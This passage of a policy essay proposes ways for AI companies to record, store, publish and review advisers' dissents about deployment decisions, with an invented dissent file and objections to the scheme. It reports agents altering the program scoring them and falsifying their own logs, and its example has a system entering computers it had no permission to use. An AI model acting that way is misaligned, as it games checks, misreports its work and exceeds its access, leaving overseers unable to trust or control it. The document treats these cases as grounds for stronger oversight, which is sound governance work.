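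These proposals mainly concern evaluators or formal challenges to a decision, so giving every adviser's dissent the same route goes a little further. The closest precedent is Anthropic's rule that its board must receive internal feedback on a Risk Report. Because directors might receive more dissents than they can read, a company could send them the full text when a dissenter's estimate exceeds the company's risk limit, and a list of the others. The Challenger inquiry gives strong evidence of what happens when managers filter warnings, but it can't show how often a board would act on an unfiltered one.

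### Keeping and publishing the file

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor hold the evidence and the challengers' names. The public would learn that a record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor's independence would be judged by who can dismiss her and who pays her pension.

A company that doesn't want its secrets stored elsewhere could give the supervisor a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from the text that no longer matches if anyone alters it. Navaie recommends tamper-evident logs for safety research that companies use to justify a deployment. The fingerprint would reveal changes to the file but couldn't restore it after a deletion, so the supervisor would still need a full copy or a guarantee that the company can't delete its own.

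Companies may also need to keep AI agents away from the records. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, write that OpenAI's agents altered the program scoring them and falsified their own activity logs during the summer's incidents. A company whose agents manage its documents should keep a copy that the agents can't change.

The closest precedent for storing objections outside the company is an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators can examine regardless of what the crew or the airline says. The disputes over disappearing messages show why a company needs outside storage, but there is no direct evidence that outside custodians have preserved dissents better than companies have. Outside storage also costs money and gives thieves another target.

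Publishing documents on a schedule means outsiders don't have to request ones they may not know exist. Wagner (2025), in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, describes asking the Environmental Protection Agency in September 2023 how it had chosen members of a science advisory board. She had received no documents by late January 2025.

Navaie offers a procedure for deciding what to withhold when publishing safety research, which a company could adapt for dissents. A committee describes who could misuse the material and how, estimates the likely harm, and considers whether redaction or restricted access would be enough. It then chooses one of four levels of disclosure, from full publication to delayed release, and sets a date or condition for reconsidering. The restriction shouldn't be approved if any of these parts is missing. A public log lists the categories of withheld material, the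 date, and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, and at least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new members.

The FDA's practice of posting disagreements over newly approved drugs is the closest precedent for publishing dissents about AI deployments. It shows that a regulator can publish dissents promptly with the decision, although drug reviews contain fewer dangerous details than some AI tests would. Publishing dissents takes staff time and risks revealing too much. The evidence from the Federal Reserve is a good reason to publish finished dissents and the answers to them rather than transcripts.

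### Checking the predictions

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a public review after a serious bad outcome or a credible sign that the process had failed. Reviewers would judge the decision rather than the result, by asking whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. They warn that judging results could lead people to avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

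The company should also review uneventful releases, on dates fixed in advance, so that it doesn't examine only the warnings that came true. Reviewers could score both sides' forecasts against what happened, while judging the person who made the decision on what she could have known at the time.

Navaie comes closest to this with calibration audits of safety research, which test whether events that a forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The closest precedent at an AI company is Anthropic's duty to review decisions to use more dangerous models internally in its next Risk Report. A review would take analysts' time and might embarrass senior people. The evidence that it would improve AI decisions is thin, and the practice is rare even among researchers. In an audit of eight AI alignment papers, Navaie scored the structured treatment of uncertainty near zero in every area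 covered.

### One dissenter's file

Suppose one of the two dissenters among the seven advisers files a complete record. She estimates a 20% risk of severe harm, while the majority estimates 1% and the company's limit is 5%. The other details are also invented.

| Entry | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Claim | The safety tests covered tasks of up to two hours. Customers will run the system for days, and it is more likely to exceed its permissions on long tasks. |
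| Probability | 20% that unrestricted use causes severe harm within a year. In 10% of three-day runs, the system will enter a computer that it has no permission to use. |
| Evidence | The system did this in two of 12 three-day trial runs. Logs attached. |
| What would change her mind | Forty three-day runs on ordinary customer tasks with no more than one such break-in. |
| Action sought | Delay the release by two weeks to do those runs, or limit customers to eight hours at a time. |
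| Decider's answer | The trial instructions tempted the system in a way that customers' instructions will not. The chance that the dissenters are right is 10%, so the overall risk is 2.9%. No delay, but customers may run the system for only 24 hours at a time until the company has done the 40 runs. |
| Review date | Three weeks after release for the 40 runs, and one year after release for severe harm. |
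| Release date | The split among the advisers and a summary of the reasons on the day of release, and the full text two years later. The log will declare that details of the break-ins are missing, with a new decision on them every six months. |

Testing the prediction about break-ins would settle the dispute much faster than testing the one about severe harm. If the majority expects break-ins in 1% of three-day runs, forty runs without one would favour the majority by about 45 to 1, while three break-ins in forty runs would favour the dissenters by about 29 to 1.

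The decider can also work out in advance which result should change her decision. If she assumes that whichever side is right about break-ins is also right about severe harm, and starts with a 10% chance that the dissenters are right, one break-in in 40 runs would put her estimate of the overall risk at about 1.5%. Two would raise it to about 5.4%, just above the company's limit. She could promise in her answer not to allow runs of several days if there are two or more break-ins. This rule would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time if the majority is right, and detect the problem about 92% of the time if the dissenters are right.

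The file also shows that the two still disagree about the time limit. The dissenter asked for eight hours, and the decider allowed 24, which is 12 times as long as the longest task in the safety tests. The 20% estimate was for unrestricted use, so a year without incidents under the limit wouldn't prove it wrong. The dissenter should add a new estimate for the approved release.

### Six objections to the scheme

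A company's lawyers might worry most about lawsuits. If the release harmed someone, the dissent would show that the company had been warned, and a jury might not consider the rest of the file. One reply is that the file would also show how seriously the company took the warning. Courts can also obtain informal messages, as they did with the memorandum that Ilya Sutskever sent as a disappearing e-mail.

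To reward good records at government agencies, Wagner suggests that courts defer more to scientific findings when an agency documents how it reached them, and that Congress could give the best-documented findings full protection. She opposes a detailed list of mandatory steps, partly because each step would give opponents another reason to sue. A legislature could adapt her idea for AI companies by passing a law that says a dissent alone does not prove negligence. Without such a law, a company that kept honest records could fare worse in court than a rival that wrote nothing down.

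Advisers may also write more cautiously if they know others will read their dissents. Speakers at Federal Reserve meetings, especially newcomers, became more cautious after the Fed began publishing transcripts. Under this scheme, however, meetings would stay private, an adviser would choose what to put in her dissent, and the supervisor could withhold her name. That should help, but nobody has tested whether it is enough. Even with a surrogate, a dissent that mentioned the trial runs would narrow the possible sources to the two people who knew about them.

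Some advisers may file dissents to protect themselves. Someone who predicted disaster before every release could always claim to have given a warning. The form makes this harder because the adviser has to give a probability, request a specific action and say what would change her mind. Reviewers can then score her forecasts by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower scores are better. If one release in 20 causes severe harm, an adviser who says 20% every time has an average score of 0.07, while one who says 5% every time has an average of 0.0475.

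Scores like these take many releases to become informative, and managers could misuse them. An adviser who correctly puts a risk at 20% will see no harm four times out of five, so a company that penalised her for one false alarm would discourage honest warnings. Requiring predictions about more frequent events, such as break-ins, would test advisers more fairly. The company would still have to tolerate some dissents made mainly for self-protection, because a rule strict enough to exclude them all would also exclude sincere objections that advisers can't yet prove.

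Leaks are a more serious problem for AI companies than for most organisations. A dissent might explain exactly how to get past the safeguards against making a biological weapon. Navaie's procedure would let the company share such details only with vetted outsiders and state publicly that it had withheld something and why. But each extra reader adds some risk, and an attacker may learn where to look from even a brief log entry. The company could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing material. Navaie lets an internal safety team replace the outside expert on the committee when the knowledge is proprietary, but a named outside reviewer must still take part when the research includes a major safety claim. The outside reviewer should be able to see the full text of a dissent before agreeing to a redaction.

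The scheme would also slow releases. Writing a one-page objection and an answer to it might take a day or two, and in the invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, three outside experts review a disagreement in three days. Emergencies need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the AGI project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, a technician who halted training might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval.

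These limits keep the paperwork short, but the action a dissenter wants may take much longer. A company could lose its lead over a competitor if it tests for another four to six weeks. Under the scheme, the company can refuse the extra tests as long as it explains why. The decider should count those weeks as time spent reducing the risk, rather than time spent recording the objection.

Most troublingly, a good record could make the dissenter easier to ignore. A chief executive could read the objection, write a thoughtful answer and go ahead with a clear conscience, much as George Ball's colleagues felt they had heard the other side on Vietnam. Borrowing a phrase from an earlier study of auditing, Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become an "expensive but meaningless" ritual. They add that a lot of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none.

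Rosenbacke and colleagues find a partial remedy in site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large internet services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and they delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. They can override the rule, but must then hold a formal review. The invented company's rule about two break-ins would work similarly, because the decider would have to break a written promise rather than just reject an argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. This would expose a company that answers every dissent but never changes a decision, although a company could improve the figure by making trivial changes.

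The decision-maker could still break the promise and accept the embarrassment. Only a veto or an outside body with the power to halt a release could prevent that, and people with such powers may hesitate to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator was concerned about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.
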